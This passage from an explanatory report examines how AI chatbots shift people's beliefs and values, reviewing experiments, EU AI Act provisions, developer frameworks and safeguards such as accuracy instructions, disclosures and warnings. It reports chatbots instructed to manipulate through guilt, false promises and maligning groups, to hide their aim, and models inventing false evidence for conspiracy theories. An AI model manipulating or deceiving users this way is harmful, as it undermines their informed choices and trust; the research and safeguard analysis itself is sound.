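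Use of manipulative tactics was a poor predictor of whether the chatbot changed people's opinions. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false promises, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. People changed their opinions less often when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned some other group. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

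How much the test can show about values depends on the task. In the investment task, people said how they would divide a sum to make the most profit over five years. Since everyone had the same goal, a new answer mostly reflects a new belief about the funds. In the health task, they chose between a stronger supplement with more side effects and a milder, safer one. A chatbot could change that choice by making side effects seem less likely or by making people mind them less, and the researchers could not have told which had happened. The test would also miss any change in values that didn't affect the person's choice.

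A short values questionnaire before and after the conversation would partly fix this. With about 3,400 people per group, the researchers could have detected a shift of about 0.07 standard deviations (using the formula n = 16/d²). The shift Rahman and colleagues found with ChatGPT was seven times as large. The test would also need a chatbot with no hidden goal, because the models that caused that shift had no such goal.

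### What the rules say a chatbot must not distort

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The ban applies only if the system also appreciably impairs their "ability to make an informed decision", leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that such conditions must all be met. The ban mentions neither beliefs nor values. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material to Article 5 but left the rules on manipulation unchanged.

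A law about behaviour can still cover changed values. If a chatbot used guilt to make a user care so little about her own future that she gave away her savings, the ban might well apply. But the company could reply that she had all the facts and so made an informed decision. Nadia's case is harder still, because even if someone had secretly instructed her chatbot to keep her working, which might count as manipulative, her lost friendships may not count as significant harm. Recital 29 of the Act, which explains the ban, singles out damage to physical or psychological health and to financial interests, though it doesn't exclude other harms.

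Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way. This ban doesn't require that the person's ability to make an informed decision be impaired, so it may be easier to apply when a chatbot changes what a child cares about.

Nobody knows how courts would decide such cases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban on manipulation as covering unintentional manipulation. About a year after the ban took effect in February 2025, the Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

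The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, comes closer to the distinction between beliefs and values. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies signing the voluntary code must consider, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and biological and other weapons. It describes the risk as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. Elsewhere the code mentions that a model may be misaligned with human values, but not that it may change them. A company could still include changed values among the wider risks to society that it looks for under the code.

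Some developers have written similar rules for themselves. In September 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still classifies harmful manipulation as misuse. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold "exploratory". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little external accountability. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models.

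Both the European code and Google's threshold are better suited to propaganda than to a gradual drift in values. If millions of people came to care more about achievement because of how a popular chatbot discusses their choices, no strategy or misuse would be involved.

### Instructing a chatbot to be accurate

Costello and colleagues tested a safeguard aimed at false claims. In an experiment with 818 people, they told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments for or against a conspiracy theory. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. When it argued against the theory, belief still fell by 11.0 points, which was not significantly less than without the instruction.

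The instruction reduced the harm in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try to, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the model's arguments were about 64% as effective as before, equivalent to a rise in belief of 7 to 8 points. Weaker arguments explain a little over half of the reduction, and the conversations in which the model did not promote the theory explain the rest.

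The instruction cut the share of plainly false claims in GPT-4o's arguments for a theory from 23% to 6%, but the model could still mislead people by selecting true facts. In the quarter of conversations where the claims were most accurate, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points.

Whoever controls the chatbot also chooses whether to include the instruction, and someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory will leave it out. Developers can instead train a model to be accurate by default, but they have done so very unevenly. When Costello and colleagues allowed newer models to invent evidence for a theory, about 4% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's, 82% of Grok 4's and 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

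Accuracy does little to protect values directly, because a chatbot can change them without making any false claims. It may help indirectly, by preventing lies like the one that led Ben to start campaigning.

### Labels, disclosures and warnings

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether knowing this protects people. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

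Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked with an AI, and 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. People who saw the instructions argued back more, found the chatbot more manipulative, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign.

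The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, because the version shown to the third group combined the aim, the method and the order to hide it. The effect may also weaken as people get used to disclosures. People running a deceptive campaign could lie about its instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a general warning may work about as well. They told people in a few sentences that chatbots can make mistakes, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's political views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The average reduction was only about 2 points out of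 100, because many of the conversations had small effects even without a warning. In the second experiment, also telling some people which way the chatbot would argue didn't reduce persuasion significantly further.

| Safeguard | Effect on persuasion | What people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy instruction, chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory | 62% smaller | Belief |
| Accuracy instruction, chatbot argues against it | No significant change | Belief |
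| Label saying the content is AI-generated | No meaningful change | Attitude |
| Label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | About 50% smaller | Attitude |
| Short warning about AI persuasion | 48% smaller | Mostly attitudes |

Unlike fact-checking, a warning could in principle protect values as well as beliefs. Someone who knows that a chatbot is meant to persuade her can be on guard against an appeal to guilt or loyalty as well as a dubious statistic. But neither experiment tested this. One of the 15 questions in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment was whether the country would have fewer problems with "more emphasis on traditional family ties". People may well answer that largely from their values, but each group had only about 27 people per question, too few to show whether the warning worked for that one.

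A warning about motives is also less useful when the chatbot has none, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. A company could instead warn users about a measured effect, for example that people who discuss a decision with this chatbot tend to rate achievement as more important afterwards. That warning might at least lead a user to wait a day before quitting her job.

Warnings may weaken honest persuasion too. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in trust in AI, but they did not test whether people became better at telling a fair argument from a misleading one. If a warned user discounts everything a chatbot tells her, she may also ignore a correction she needs. The accuracy instruction has an advantage here because it weakened arguments for conspiracy theories much more than arguments against them.

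### Limiting a chatbot's moral influence

A chatbot could protect values more directly by helping users state their priorities before it discusses a decision. Nadia might write that she wants a more interesting job, but not if it means seeing less of her friends. When she later asked about a promotion, the chatbot could remind her of this and ask whether it was still true. Franklin and colleagues' emphasis on preferences about preferences suggests that she could also say which kinds of influence she would welcome.

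However, the experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed suggest that stating a priority can change it. A chatbot that asked Nadia only about her career goals could therefore strengthen them while appearing to respect her wishes. Stating priorities might also make some values more resistant to later attack, by giving people the arguments that Gregory Maio thinks they often lack. None of the experiments described so far tested whether stating priorities protects people from a persuasive chatbot.

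A chatbot could also present several moral views. If the resident asks whether jobs should come before the forest, it could explain why thoughtful people disagree and what each side would give up. This should help protect users from one-sided arguments, but someone still has to choose which views to include and how sympathetically to present them. Some moral questions also shouldn't get a balanced debate, such as when a user asks whether he may hit his child. The experiments on AI and values did not compare a chatbot that presents several views with one that defends a single view, so how much protection this offers is unknown.

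On personal questions, a chatbot could decline to give verdicts like the ones Sharma and colleagues found. If a user asked whether her partner was treating her badly, the chatbot might ask what happened, point out what she doesn't know about her partner's side, and leave the judgement to her.

Avoiding verdicts is not enough to prevent influence. Rahman and colleagues told their models not to give verdicts, and people's priorities still shifted for a while. Avoiding verdicts may still reduce influence, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no comparison group whose chatbot gave them. Withholding a verdict can also harm people. A woman whose partner controls her money and threatens her may need someone to tell her plainly that this is abuse. If the chatbot won't, she may conclude that whether it is abuse is a matter of opinion, or ask a less careful chatbot.

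### Comparing a user's values over time

None of these options would reveal a slow change that happened anyway. Detecting one would require surveying users repeatedly, which is much less reliable for one person than for a group because people answer a little differently each time, even when nothing has changed.

If the standard deviation between people is s, and the correlation between their first and second answers is r, then the standard deviation of these ordinary changes is

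s × √(2 × (1 − r))

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, s was about 0.84 points. If we assume r is 0.75, ordinary changes have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the 0.43-point shift among people who talked with ChatGPT. An alarm set at a rise of 0.43 points would wrongly flag nearly a quarter of users whose values had not changed. Reducing that to one in forty would require a threshold of about 1.2 points, and the alarm would then miss most shifts of the size found in the experiment.

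Monitoring would also create a serious privacy problem. A record of what someone cares about, and of which conversations changed her values, would be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate her. An employer, an advertiser or a government might try to obtain it. Keeping the record on her own device would reduce this risk, but would make it harder for researchers to notice that a chatbot was changing many people's values in the same way.

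Companies could avoid much of the problem by surveying volunteers and publishing only averages. The averages would not tell Nadia whether her own values had changed. But if researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to use her chatbot less, or to use a different version, the surveys could show whether the chatbot was changing its users' values.

Even a reliable measurement of how someone's values changed would not show whether the change should be prevented. People sometimes ask a chatbot to help them become more patient or less jealous. A system designed to keep everyone's values as they are would block that help and preserve prejudices that people might otherwise outgrow.
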